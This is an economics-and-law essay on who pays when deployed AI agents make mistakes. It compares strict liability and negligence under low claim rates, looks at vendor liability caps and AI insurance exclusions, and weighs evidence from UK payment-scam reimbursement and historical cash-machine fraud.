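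A version of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) would have made businesses keep a process for complaints from customers who couldn't reach a person, but legislators dropped that requirement too. The complaints would have given prosecutors a record of where the handoff was failing.

The law leaves a business's other duties in place, so a large retailer can't defend against a negligence claim by showing that a clerk was available within 15 minutes. Whether the retailer tests and monitors its agent still depends on what the courts demand and how many misled customers bring claims.

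## When deployers do not pay for the harm they cause

Few people sue over $100. The customer who bought the lamp may never learn that the agent was wrong, or may assume that she misread its answer. If she does find out, and values her time at $20 an hour, five hours of emails and forms would cancel out the $100. Jake Moffatt needed more than a year to win C$812.02. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* cites lawyers' fees and slow courts as further reasons why victims abandon small claims.

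The claim rate is the share of the harm that the deployer pays for. Suppose 70% of misled customers notice the error, 40% of those complain, and 80% of the complaints succeed. The claim rate is then 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 22%, even though at least 40% of the remaining cases pass each step.

### What a low claim rate does under strict liability

If *r* is the claim rate, a strictly liable shop keeps

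*x + r p(x)h*

as low as possible, where *x* is again its spending on care and *p(x)h* the expected harm. It stops spending when the last dollar of care prevents 1/*r* dollars of harm, instead of one dollar. At a claim rate of 25%, a precaution has to prevent $4 of harm for every dollar it costs.

Monitoring alone costs $100,000 and prevents $400,000 of harm, or $4 per dollar spent, so the shop buys it once the claim rate passes 25%. Adding testing costs another $150,000 and prevents another $300,000 of harm, or $2 per dollar spent, so the shop adds it once the claim rate passes 50%. The table shows the shop's yearly bill for precautions and damages at four claim rates.

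| Precautions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **$200,000** | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Monitoring | $220,000 | **$340,000** | $460,000 | $700,000 |
| Testing | $250,000 | $350,000 | $450,000 | $650,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | $310,000 | $370,000 | **$430,000** | **$550,000** |
| All of them | $530,000 | $560,000 | $590,000 | $650,000 |

When the shop pays for only 20% of the harm it causes, it takes no precautions, and its customers lose $1,000,000 and recover $200,000. When it pays for 60%, it takes the same precautions as a shop that pays for all the harm. Strict liability can therefore preserve the incentive to take precautions even when much of the harm goes unclaimed, but below 50% the shop starts to skip precautions that are worth their cost.

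As fewer victims claim compensation, deployers give up the easiest precautions last. Giving the agent the current returns policy takes a shop ten minutes and might prevent thousands of dollars of harm, so the shop would do it even if hardly anyone claimed.

A strictly liable shop also gains from lowering the claim rate. At a claim rate of 60%, it pays $430,000. If it hid its complaint form and the rate fell to 30%, it would stop testing and pay $280,000, or $150,000 less. Its customers' uncompensated losses would rise from $120,000 to $420,000.

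### Negligence and the harm that care would have prevented

Under an accurate negligence rule, a shop that tests and monitors pays $250,000 whatever the claim rate. A shop that does neither pays for the claimed share of $1,000,000 in harm, which exceeds $250,000 once the claim rate passes 25%. A shop that only monitors pays $100,000 plus the claimed share of $600,000 in harm, which also exceeds $250,000 above 25%. The shop therefore takes both precautions at any claim rate above 25%, whereas under strict liability the rate must reach 50%. It also has less reason to hide its complaint form, because it pays $250,000 whether the claim rate is 60% or 30%.

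This advantage depends on making a careless shop pay for all the harm its agent causes, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. Mark Grady argued in 1983 that courts don't do this, and Kahan worked out how this affects incentives in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989).

Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, repeats Kahan's example of a stadium whose fence is nine feet high but should be ten. The owner's carelessness causes the harm done by balls that cross at between nine and ten feet, but higher balls would have cleared a proper fence too, so the owner should not pay for the harm they do. According to Ben-Shahar, the common law already limits damages in this way, although most economic models before Kahan's left this limit out.

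For the refund agent, $300,000 of harm a year would clear the ten-foot fence, because it happens even with testing and monitoring. A shop without either precaution would owe damages on $700,000 instead of $1,000,000. A shop that only monitored would owe them on $300,000, and one that only tested on $200,000. At a claim rate of 40%, the limit changes the shop's choice:

| Precautions | Strict liability | Negligence, damages for all harm | Negligence, damages for preventable harm |
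|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $400,000 | $280,000 |
| Monitoring | **$340,000** | $340,000 | **$220,000** |
| Testing | $350,000 | $350,000 | $230,000 |
| Testing and monitoring | $370,000 | **$250,000** | $250,000 |

With the limit, the shop drops testing, as it would under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove the general result in two lines. Write *L(x)* for the expected harm and *x\** for due care. A shop takes due care rather than some lower level *x* only if

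*x\* ≤ x + r[L(x) − L(x\*)]*.

Moving the last term to the left gives

*x\* + rL(x\*) ≤ x + rL(x)*,

which is the comparison a strictly liable shop makes. The thresholds of 25% and 50% therefore apply under both rules. Negligence with this limit still leaves the residual harm with customers, so it loses its advantage over strict liability in care and keeps its disadvantage in activity level.

The burden of proving causation also affects these thresholds. If courts presume that a shop's carelessness caused the loss and the shop can't rebut the presumption, it pays for the whole loss, and the threshold for taking both precautions drops back to 25%.

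### Shops that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. In the standard analysis, Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), an injurer disregards any liability beyond its assets.

Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a shop's agent discloses a stranger's address and this leads to an assault and $100,000 in damages. A $1,000 filter would cut the chance to 0.5%. The filter prevents $1,500 of expected harm, so the shop ought to buy it. But a strictly liable shop with $40,000 in assets can't lose more than that. The filter saves it only 1.5% of $40,000, or $600, so it doesn't buy the filter. It would need about $67,000 in assets before the filter was worth buying.

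Under negligence with damages for all harm, the filter eliminates the shop's 2% risk of having to pay, so $50,000 is enough. With Kahan's limit on damages, the figure returns to $67,000, and having 40% of the money has the same effect as a 40% claim rate.

But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the two problems often differ. Wrong refund promises number in the thousands, and precautions reduce the total damages instead of the chance of a single accident. Suppose every misled customer claims, and the shop pays for precautions from its sales and for damages from its savings. A strictly liable shop with savings of $400,000 could afford the $300,000 in damages that a well-run agent causes. It would still do better to take no precautions and lose the $400,000, because testing, monitoring and damages would together cost $550,000. Such a shop takes both precautions if its savings exceed $550,000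 and otherwise takes neither.

Under negligence, savings of $250,000 are enough to give a shop an incentive to take due care, since due care costs that much. Kahan's limit doesn't change this, because a shop that takes no care would still owe $700,000, far more than it has. Negligence therefore has an advantage for poorly funded shops that cause many small losses.

A shop that may go bankrupt can also spend too much on care. If the money for precautions comes out of the savings that victims would otherwise collect, the victims in effect pay for part of them. With a 20% chance of a ruinous accident, each dollar of precaution costs the owner only 80 cents on average, because after such an accident the dollar would have gone to the victims anyway. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that this can lead firms with moderate assets to take too much care, while the poorest still take too little. If some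 harm goes unclaimed, an overcautious firm's care can fall closer to the right level.

A legislature could require every deployer to hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell objects that this shuts out firms that could easily pay for the harm they can be expected to cause. For example, a chemical plant may have expected losses of $100,000 and a worst case of several million. Similarly, a rule that every shop must hold $100,000 would keep small shops from using an agent whose address errors cost $500 a year on average. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes the same objection to insurance requirements.

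Another remedy is to let victims collect from a company with more money, such as the shop's parent company. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the richer company can control the poorer one. A parent company can order the shop to buy the filter, but a bank that has only lent the shop money would find that harder.

### Making up for missing claims

If customers claim for only a fifth of the harm, a court can restore the shop's incentive by awarding each customer who claims five times their loss. A well-run agent's 3,000 wrong promises would then lead to 600 awards of $500, which equals the $300,000 of harm. In general, the multiplier is the inverse of the claim rate. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence ordinarily justifies extra damages if, and only if, an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

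A range of multipliers can produce the right precautions. The shop's choice depends on the ratio of its total payments to the harm, which equals the multiplier times the claim rate. Under strict liability, the shop tests and monitors whenever this ratio is between 0.5 and about 1.67. At a 20% claim rate, any multiplier from 2.5 to 8.3 would work. Above a ratio of 1.67, adding human review saves the shop money even though the review costs $250,000 and prevents only $150,000 of harm.

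The award could easily overshoot, since more people would claim $500 than $100. Suppose the fivefold award raised the claim rate from 20% to 40%. The shop would then pay twice the harm. Its total cost would be $850,000 with testing and monitoring alone and $800,000 with review added, so it would add review, at a net loss to society of $100,000 a year.

Errors in damages distort how much the shop uses the agent more easily than they distort its choice of precautions. At a ratio of 0.5, the shop pays 40 cents for each conversation that costs society 55, so it uses the agent too much even though it takes the right care. With the overshoot, it pays 80 cents and gives up conversations that were worth having. Under an accurate negligence rule, a careful shop pays no damages, so an excessive multiplier doesn't affect it. If the legal standard is uncertain, a large multiplier gives the shop even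 more reason to take too much care.

American courts rarely award damages on this basis. Polinsky and Shavell point out that punitive damages depend on how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is, instead of on its chance of escaping liability. A court would probably award nothing extra for an honest mistake about a lamp. Many states' consumer-protection laws allow double or triple damages, though often only for deliberate deception. If triple damages were available for the refund agent's errors, a claim rate of 17% would be enough for the shop to take both precautions.

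Multiplying damages does not strengthen the incentive of a deployer that already can't pay the original amount. A company with $40,000 stands to lose the same $40,000 whether a court orders it to pay $100,000 or $500,000.

A class action directly raises the claim rate by combining many claims in one suit. No lawyer would take a $100 case, but 3,000 of them are worth $300,000. The suit also covers customers who never noticed their loss. The shop's monitoring logs may be the best record of who those customers are, which gives the shop another reason not to keep logs.

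Customers can more easily bring a class action over a scripted chatbot, which gives everyone the same false sentence, than over a language model that words each answer differently. Companies can also block class actions in their contract terms. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone, the US Supreme Court let AT&T enforce a contract that required customers to bring their claims individually.

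Consumer associations can act without waiting for victims, as a German association did against Aesthetify, but an order to stop making a false statement doesn't compensate anyone for the harm already done. Since 2023, European Union law has required member states to let approved bodies seek compensation for consumers as well. Such a body would strengthen a deployer's incentives most by suing over losses too small for anyone else to pursue.

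A fine can cover the harm that damages don't. If customers recovered 20% of the harm, an authority could charge the shop for the other 80%. The fine would be $240,000 for a shop that tested and monitored and $400,000 for one that only tested, so between damages and the fine, a shop that dropped monitoring would pay for all the added harm. The authority would need to know the agent's error rate to set this fine, though. A flat fine for each proven error would have the same weakness as damages if most errors stayed hidden. Safety regulation can avoid the problem by requiring precautions in advance.

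### Who pays under the developer's contract

The shop pays a customer who wins her claim and may then try to recover the money from the developer, but their contract usually limits how much. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, a law firm's commentary on a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, reports that most AI suppliers cap their total liability at twelve months of fees. Under that cap, a shop that pays $100,000 a year can recover at most $100,000, however large its loss.

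Individual developers' terms follow this pattern. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's commercial terms that limits each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. OpenAI's cap has exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and duties to indemnify (cover someone else's liability), according to ConductAtlas (2026).

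Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. In its sample, 88% of AI suppliers capped their own liability and 38% capped the customer's. The figures for ordinary online software were similar, at 81% and 44%. Common Paper's 2026 figures cover a different set of software contracts. In that set, 99% expressed a cap as a multiple of fees, and 96% set it at one times fees.

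The larger difference between AI and ordinary software contracts is in what suppliers promise. Only 17% of the AI contracts in TermScout's sample contained a warranty that the product would work as its documentation describes, compared with 42% of ordinary software contracts. A shop that finds its agent less accurate than advertised may therefore have no claim, even for losses below the cap.

AI suppliers' indemnities seldom cover the harm agents cause, because they mostly concern copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover claims that its models' output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions, but that doesn't include a false promise about a refund. OpenAI's agreement with business customers (OpenAI, 2025) makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through the customer's own application. Only a third of the AI suppliers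 in TermScout's sample offered even the copyright indemnity. 蕃新聞 (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reports that many suppliers of agents now limit it to infringement they knew about, and a customer can hardly ever prove that they knew.

These terms leave the deployer's incentive largely intact and weaken the developer's. Suppose a developer did agree to reimburse the refund shop for up to $100,000 in damages a year. The shop would owe $300,000 if it tested and monitored the agent, and $500,000 if it dropped monitoring. It would get $100,000 back either way, so monitoring would still save it $200,000 in damages. But because the developer would pay the full $100,000 in both cases, a modest improvement in the agent's accuracy would save it nothing.

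An indemnity without a cap would have the opposite effect, because the shop would pay no damages and so would have no legal reason to take precautions. If the developer reimbursed a fixed share of every loss, the shop's incentive would weaken as much as if victims never claimed that share. A strictly liable shop would skip testing if the developer reimbursed more than half of each loss.

It is better for each company to pay for the errors it can prevent. According to 蕃新聞, small suppliers often refuse broad indemnities because they don't control how the underlying model was trained. The report advises customers to ask these suppliers to cover at least what they do control, such as their own fine-tuning data, the documents the agent consults and the filters on its output, and to pass on any indemnity they have from the model's developer. The advice concerns copyright, but the same division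 of liability would suit cases where an agent wrongly promises a refund.

Large buyers are slowly beginning to get more contractual protection. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, an article from the law firm Morgan Lewis, observes that sophisticated buyers of AI agents now push for performance warranties, audit rights, and liability tied to results. Suppliers resist some of these terms. The National Law Review suggests that if a supplier won't indemnify inaccurate output, the customer should use that refusal as leverage to negotiate duties for the supplier to detect errors or keep a person involved. Such duties can be worth more than an indemnity because they oblige the supplier to prevent errors.

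### What insurers have stopped covering

The deployer's own insurance is becoming less likely to pay. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that insurers never designed conventional policies for AI agents and that disputes over them may already be forming. Honigman says the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in general liability policies for 2026. These remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Several large insurers have adopted these exclusions or similar ones.

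The exclusion hardly affects coverage for the lamp customer's loss, because general liability policies don't usually cover purely financial harm anyway. It matters more in the case of the stranger's address, because an assault causes bodily injury, which those policies usually do cover. Policies for professional mistakes are closer to what a refund shop needs, but Honigman notes that the technology version covers companies that sell technology services, and a shop that only uses somebody else's agent doesn't sell such services.

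Some insurers have written broader exclusions. According to *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*, a guide for companies that use AI in client work, W. R. Berkley's exclusion removes coverage for all AI-related claims from its policies for directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. Hamilton's removes coverage for any professional claim that involves generative AI in any way. Honigman cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025, and that policies fully covered only about half of those losses.

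Excluding AI from a liability policy can make a deployer more careful. If an older policy covered an agent's mistakes unintentionally, the premium didn't depend on whether the deployer monitored the agent, and the insurer paid for harm that monitoring could have prevented. Once the insurer excludes AI, a deployer with enough money to pay for the harm bears the loss itself, so it again has the full incentive to prevent it. Shavell shows that a ban on liability insurance can have this effect, and mentions that the Soviet Union had one, apparently for this reason.

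For a shop with little money, the exclusion mostly harms victims. An assault still can't cost the shop more than its $40,000, and nobody pays the other $60,000.

### When insurance preserves the incentive

Insurance keeps a deployer careful if the insurer can see its precautions and set the premium accordingly. Suppose every harmed customer files a claim and the shop buys full cover under strict liability. A fair premium is $300,000 with testing and monitoring, $600,000 with monitoring alone, and $1,000,000 with neither. The shop's total costs are the same as without insurance, so it still chooses testing and monitoring, at a total cost of $550,000.

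If the insurer can't see the precautions, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the shop takes them. A shop that had paid $300,000 for full cover could drop both precautions and save $250,000. Claims would rise to $1,000,000, and the premium would eventually rise too. Shavell concludes that firms in this position buy only partial cover, which leaves them some reason to take care. If the refund shop paid more than half of every claim itself, it would still test and monitor.

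An insurer can learn how careful a shop is by inspecting its test results and monitoring logs, and by counting claims. A shop that takes both precautions makes 3,000 wrong promises a year and one that takes neither makes 10,000, so even if only a modest share led to claims, the insurer would soon be able to tell which kind of shop it was insuring. Counting claims doesn't help with assaults, because a shop may go decades without one whether or not it has a filter.

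Compulsory insurance addresses the shop that can't pay for the harm it causes. Without the filter, full cover for the assault risk costs $2,000 a year. A shop with only $40,000 expects to lose just $800 a year if uninsured, so three-fifths of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. With the filter, the shop would spend $1,500 on the filter and premium together, which is still more than $800, so if it cares only about averages it will choose to buy neither.

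If the law required insurance and the insurer could see whether the shop had installed the filter, installing it would cut the premium from $2,000 to $500. The shop would spend the $1,000 on the filter to save $1,500. If the insurer couldn't see the filter, the shop wouldn't buy it, because doing so wouldn't lower the premium. A shop with $80,000 would then be less careful than if it were uninsured, when it would have spent the $1,000 to avoid $1,200 in expected losses. Compulsory insurance would still compensate the victim, and the shop would still have to weigh the premium when deciding whether to use the agent at all.

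Insurance does not solve the problem of unclaimed harm, because an insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay. At a claim rate of 20%, testing and monitoring would lower the refund shop's premium by only $140,000, so the shop would not spend $250,000 on them.

The party that can be insured most cheaply may also not be the one that can best prevent the harm. Li and colleagues describe a 2019 report by a European Union expert group, which said that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them or insure against them most cheaply. A developer that serves 1,000 shops can probably buy cover for all of them for less than the shops would pay separately. But its insurer would have to know whether each shop keeps its returns policy up to date.

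A few insurers have begun to tie AI cover to evidence of care. *AI in Client-Facing Contracts* reports that by January 2026 several insurers required companies to give warranties about their AI governance at renewal, including evidence that their client contracts mention AI. An insurer that checks only these documents will reward deployers for good paperwork even if they don't test their agents.

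Insurance based on measured performance comes closer to what the theory requires. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. If an agent gave correct answers 95% of the time when Armilla assessed it and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay. The deployer would still pay for the errors it already knew about, so it would gain by reducing them. But it would have less reason to watch for a decline that its insurer would pay for, unless the policy required monitoring.

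## Whether liability makes firms more careful

The refund shop compares its possible bills and buys the precautions that make the total smallest. Real companies may not respond this way. The managers who run an agent may never see what the company pays in damages, or they may already be careful because they fear losing customers or breaking a regulation. In that case liability would add legal fees but little extra care.

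### The case that firms are careful already

Shavell's models supply much of the case for strict liability, but he is also one of its best-known sceptics. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) concluded that letting customers sue manufacturers often does more harm than good when the product is widely sold, as cars and medicines are. They count only the extra care that firms take because of liability. Firms already lose customers when their products prove dangerous. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Regulators also set safety standards for cars, drugs, aircraft and toys. Meanwhile, for every dollar that victims receive from lawsuits, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs.

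In the refund agent example, much depends on what the shop would do without liability. In one calculation, Polinsky and Shavell assume that each side's legal costs equal a third of the harm. At that rate, if every misled customer claimed under strict liability, a shop that tested and monitored its agent would cause $300,000 of harm a year, and the claims would add $200,000 in legal costs.

| What the shop would do without liability | Total cost without liability | Total cost under strict liability |
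|---|---|---|
| Take no precautions | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| Test, to protect its reputation | **$650,000** | $750,000 |

Strict liability saves $250,000 if the shop would otherwise do nothing. If fear of losing customers already makes the shop test, strict liability costs $100,000 more than it saves. That result would change if claims cost less. It would also change under an accurate negligence rule, because customers would have little reason to sue a careful shop.

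Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that liability helps much by making risky products dearer. Let *H* be the expected harm from one purchase and *λ* the fraction by which buyers underestimate it. Without liability, the product seems cheaper than it really is by *λH*. With liability, the price includes the harm but also the seller's legal costs, and buyers expect some legal costs of their own, so the product seems too expensive by (2 − *λ*)*H*/3. If demand is a straight line, the loss from bad purchases grows with the square of the gap. The two losses are therefore equal when

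*λ* = (2 − *λ*)/3, or *λ* = ½.

Liability improves buying decisions only if people underestimate the harm by more than half. Polinsky and Shavell think buyers of widely sold products rarely make so large an error, because newspapers, magazines and regulators constantly report on those products. But a customer who has never considered that a shop's AI agent might be wrong doesn't account for the harm at all.

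For evidence on safety, they rely mainly on three products. In each case lawsuits multiplied and accidents did not obviously fall.

- **Small aircraft.** The industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates fell more slowly in the two decades after strict liability arrived, around 1970, than in the two decades before. Another study found that strict liability made flying more dangerous, because new planes became so expensive that people kept flying old ones.
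- **Cars.** John Graham found no measurable effect on road deaths between 1950 and 1988. In five case studies, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank, he judged that liability had sometimes hastened a safety improvement but had never been necessary for one.
- **The vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.** Lawsuits rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine stayed the same, its price rose twentyfold, and more than a million fewer young children received it.

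Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that their argument against liability is weaker under some conditions, and those conditions apply to most deployers. They say that customers react weakly to harms that are small, rare, hard to trace or hidden. A wrong refund promise is small, rare and easy to miss. They also expect reputation and regulation to work less well for products with few buyers, and they think liability to strangers is easier to justify because strangers can't respond by buying elsewhere. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to the developer of a famous model, whose failures make the news, than to a shop whose agent misstates the returns policy.

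### Goldberg and Zipursky's reply

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that hardly any body of law could pass the test Polinsky and Shavell set. Few researchers have studied whether liability deters, and they have had to use poor data. Two earlier reviews of the same research reached no conclusion. Goldberg and Zipursky object to treating an absence of proof as a reason to abolish liability, particularly when nobody demands the same proof for markets or regulators. The case for market discipline rests on a handful of scandals, and customers often learn of a danger too late. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall.

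They also argue that reputation, regulation and lawsuits depend on each other. A lawsuit can uncover documents that lead to a newspaper story, and the story can prompt a regulator to act. If legislators eliminated the lawsuits, reputation and regulation might weaken too. If lawsuits and regulation did duplicate each other, that would be as good a reason to cut regulation as to cut lawsuits.

The choice of products is also open to question. A plane needs most of its safety technology just to fly, so its maker would work hard on safety under any liability rule. Vaccine makers can change little because biology and regulators limit the alternatives. An online shop, however, can change its agent's instructions in an afternoon. The reply seems right on this point, and the aircraft and vaccine studies probably provide little evidence about chatbots.

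Goldberg and Zipursky point to interviews that George Eads and Peter Reuter held in 1983 with executives of large firms. The executives said that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, but that they could seldom tell from it what to change. Polinsky and Shavell leave out such interviews because interviews don't measure accidents.

### Contracts in place of lawsuits

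Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, makes a different case against lawsuits. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he rejects the belief that AI is free from liability until legislators act. In the second part, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argues that a contract is usually the best way for a developer and its customers to divide foreseeable losses. He compares lawsuits to a casino in which a few lucky people win large sums.

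He imagines AI systems negotiating a separate contract for each use of an agent. A developer might cover millions of dollars of losses for a florist and much less for a hospital. In return for joining the scheme, the developer would be immune from tort claims. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic facts about how reliable their models are.

Such contracts could reward precautions well. A developer might charge the refund shop less if the shop monitored its agent, much as insurers charge careful customers less. But the contracts deployers sign today mostly cap what the developer pays, and a contract between the shop and the developer doesn't bind the stranger whose address the agent gives out. Ball's contracts could include terms to protect outsiders, though nobody would bargain on their behalf.

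A reader commented on the essay that third parties are the main issue in the liability debate. A third party would decide what to accept in a contract based on what he could win in court without one. If the law gave him nothing, a developer would have no reason to offer him anything. The reader added that high legal costs deter victims too, and that the sensible response is to lower those costs instead of abolishing liability.

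Ball also has more moderate proposals. Companies or a standards body could write best practices, and a firm that followed them would be safe from liability. A firm with a better idea could ignore the practices and insure itself. This would remove much of the uncertainty that negligence creates, but a firm that complied would gain nothing from doing more than the practices require.

Ball distrusts courts more than his proposals suggest. A comment on Hyperdimensional, apparently his own, calls it "wishful thinking" to assume that negligence will work and objects to leaving technical decisions to judges and juries. That objection is stronger when a court must judge how a company trained a frontier model than when it must judge whether a shop ever tested its agent with questions about clearance items. It is also weaker against strict liability, under which courts don't have to decide whether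 a company was careful enough.

### Liability alongside regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when firms know more about the risk than officials do. It is also cheaper in one respect, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must visit careful and careless firms alike. Regulation works well when firms can't pay or victims don't sue.

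Liability suits the refund agent in one respect, because the shop knows more about it than an official could, but most of the shop's customers won't sue. The case for regulation is stronger for an agent that advises on drug doses, because it could do more harm than a small pharmacy can pay for and officials already have expertise in medicines. Shavell thought activities with serious risks to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

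A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that combining liability with regulation is generally best because each partly covers the other's weakness. Regulators lack information, and liability deters less when firms escape paying. When customers claim for only 20% of the harm, the refund shop takes no precautions, and a rule requiring testing would cut the total cost from $1,000,000 to $650,000. Liability would still give the shop a reason to keep the agent's returns policy current, which an inspector might never think to check.

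The United States mostly lacks regulation of this kind. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that Washington is in "complete political gridlock" and that firms like his can act almost as private attorneys general. He has an interest in saying so, but it is fair to point out that lawsuits can proceed while Washington is stalled. If neither regulators nor customers can see how often an agent is wrong, liability may be the only outside pressure on a deployer.

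### How close the evidence comes to AI agents

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how liability changes what deployers spend on AI agents, so the evidence has to come from comparable cases. A good comparison would involve many small losses, a firm that runs the system where they occur, and a supplier to that firm. The table ranks the main cases by how well they fit this description.

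| Case | Many small losses | Liable firm runs the system | Supplier behind it | What the evidence compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment scams in the UK | Yes | Yes | Often | Strict liability with a partly voluntary scheme |
| Cash-machine fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banks paying with customers paying |
| Medical treatment | No | Yes | For equipment | More liability for negligence with less |
| Workplace accidents | Some | Partly | Seldom | Strict liability with negligence |
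| Toxic spills | No | Yes | Seldom | Strict liability with negligence |
| Aircraft, cars and vaccines | No | No | For parts | More liability with less; for aircraft, also strict liability with earlier rules |

The two closest cases can show whether liability makes firms more careful, but not whether strict liability does so better than negligence, because neither case includes a group of firms under a negligence rule.

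### Payment scams in the United Kingdom

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 a claim, however careful the firm was. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. They may deduct up to £100, and they may refuse a customer who didn't take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable.

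Before that, many large banks followed a voluntary code. Its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most other firms refunded about 17%. Banks that received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, covers the first year of the new rule. The consultants collected monthly data from 23 firms and interviewed many of them. They found that scam losses were about 21% (£73 million a year) lower than in 2023, and that firms spent an extra £31 million to £42 million a year on preventing fraud. If the rule caused both changes, each extra pound spent on prevention stopped roughly £1.70 to £2.40 of losses.

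Most of the new effort went into monitoring. Firms most often reported better software for monitoring payments and profiling customers, and tools from outside suppliers. Some also set up specialist teams to phone customers during suspected scams and dissuade them from paying. A refund shop could similarly target its human review at suspicious cases.

The rule changed for every firm at the same time, so there is no control group. Frontier Economics instead checked whether fraud fell most where liability had risen most. Among the five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their payments, that rate fell by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by at most 23%, and at some it didn't fall at all. Firms outside the voluntary code were also more likely to describe entirely new investment. One said the rule led to a review of its fraud controls under its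 chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment". Members of the code more often said the rule had sped up plans they already had.

The comparison between firms is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm with an unusually high fraud rate one year will tend to have a lower one the next, regardless of the law. Frontier Economics concludes only that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The PSR is less careful and attributes the whole £73 million to the policy.

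Criminals may also have moved to scams that the rule doesn't cover, such as those that send money abroad. Losses from these rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. The evaluation puts the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year, after deducting all the firms' extra costs. If the rule caused the whole rise in foreign scams, and scams that are slow to surface fell as much as the others, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects a gain, because scams would probably have grown without the rule. A refund agent's errors can't move in this way because no criminal is behind them, but a shop could move its agent to tasks for which the shop isn't liable.

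The evaluation also bears on the sceptics' main argument, that concern for reputation is enough to make firms careful. Having to pay for fraud losses changed banks' behaviour more than publicity about them did. From October 2023 the PSR published how much fraud the largest banking groups suffered and how much they refunded. Firms told the consultants that they used these figures mostly to compare themselves with rivals, and account-switching data showed no clear loss of customers at the worst performers.

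The evidence here gives little support to another common objection to strict liability, that people who expect a refund will stop being careful. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, although some said the standard was hard to apply. PSR (2026) reports no sign of people becoming significantly less cautious in the first 18 months. But in January 2025 only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, so people could become less careful as more of them learn about it.

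The other objection is the cost of running the system. Firms reimbursed £316 million over those 18 months, or about £211 million a year. Claims handling, reporting and administration cost them an extra £13 million to £14 million a year, about 6 or 7 pence for each pound that victims received. The true figure is higher, because firms already had some of these costs under the voluntary code, but it is probably still far below the dollar or more per dollar that Polinsky and Shavell report for American product cases. The firm usually has to pay within five business days, and nobody needs a lawyer. A similar scheme for wrong promises by chatbots would raise the claim rate and cut legal costs.

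Total reimbursements hardly changed, because firms refunded a larger share of a smaller total loss, but the burden was uneven. At one firm, the annual cost of reimbursement rose by 2.6% of its revenue. Some of the consultants' interviewees also complained that the rule makes only some of the businesses involved in a scam pay. About 69% of scams start on online platforms, which owe victims nothing under the rule. AI developers are in a similar position when the law makes only deployers liable.

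### Who paid for cash-machine fraud

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, compared how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. A New York court had sided with a customer in such a dispute in *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), and federal rules then put the burden of proof on banks. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible without access to its systems.

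Anderson reported that banks in those three countries grew careless and later suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. A bank that pays for each fraud has a reason to find out which precautions work, while one that only needs to persuade a judge that its system is secure can spend a lot on looking secure.

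This is a historian's comparison of a few countries whose banks also differed in other ways, and it has no statistical test. But it closely fits a chatbot dispute in which the customer says the agent promised a refund, the shop holds the only log, and the outcome depends on who has to prove what. It is also a reason not to judge a liability rule by how much it makes deployers spend.

### Strict liability against negligence outside the laboratory

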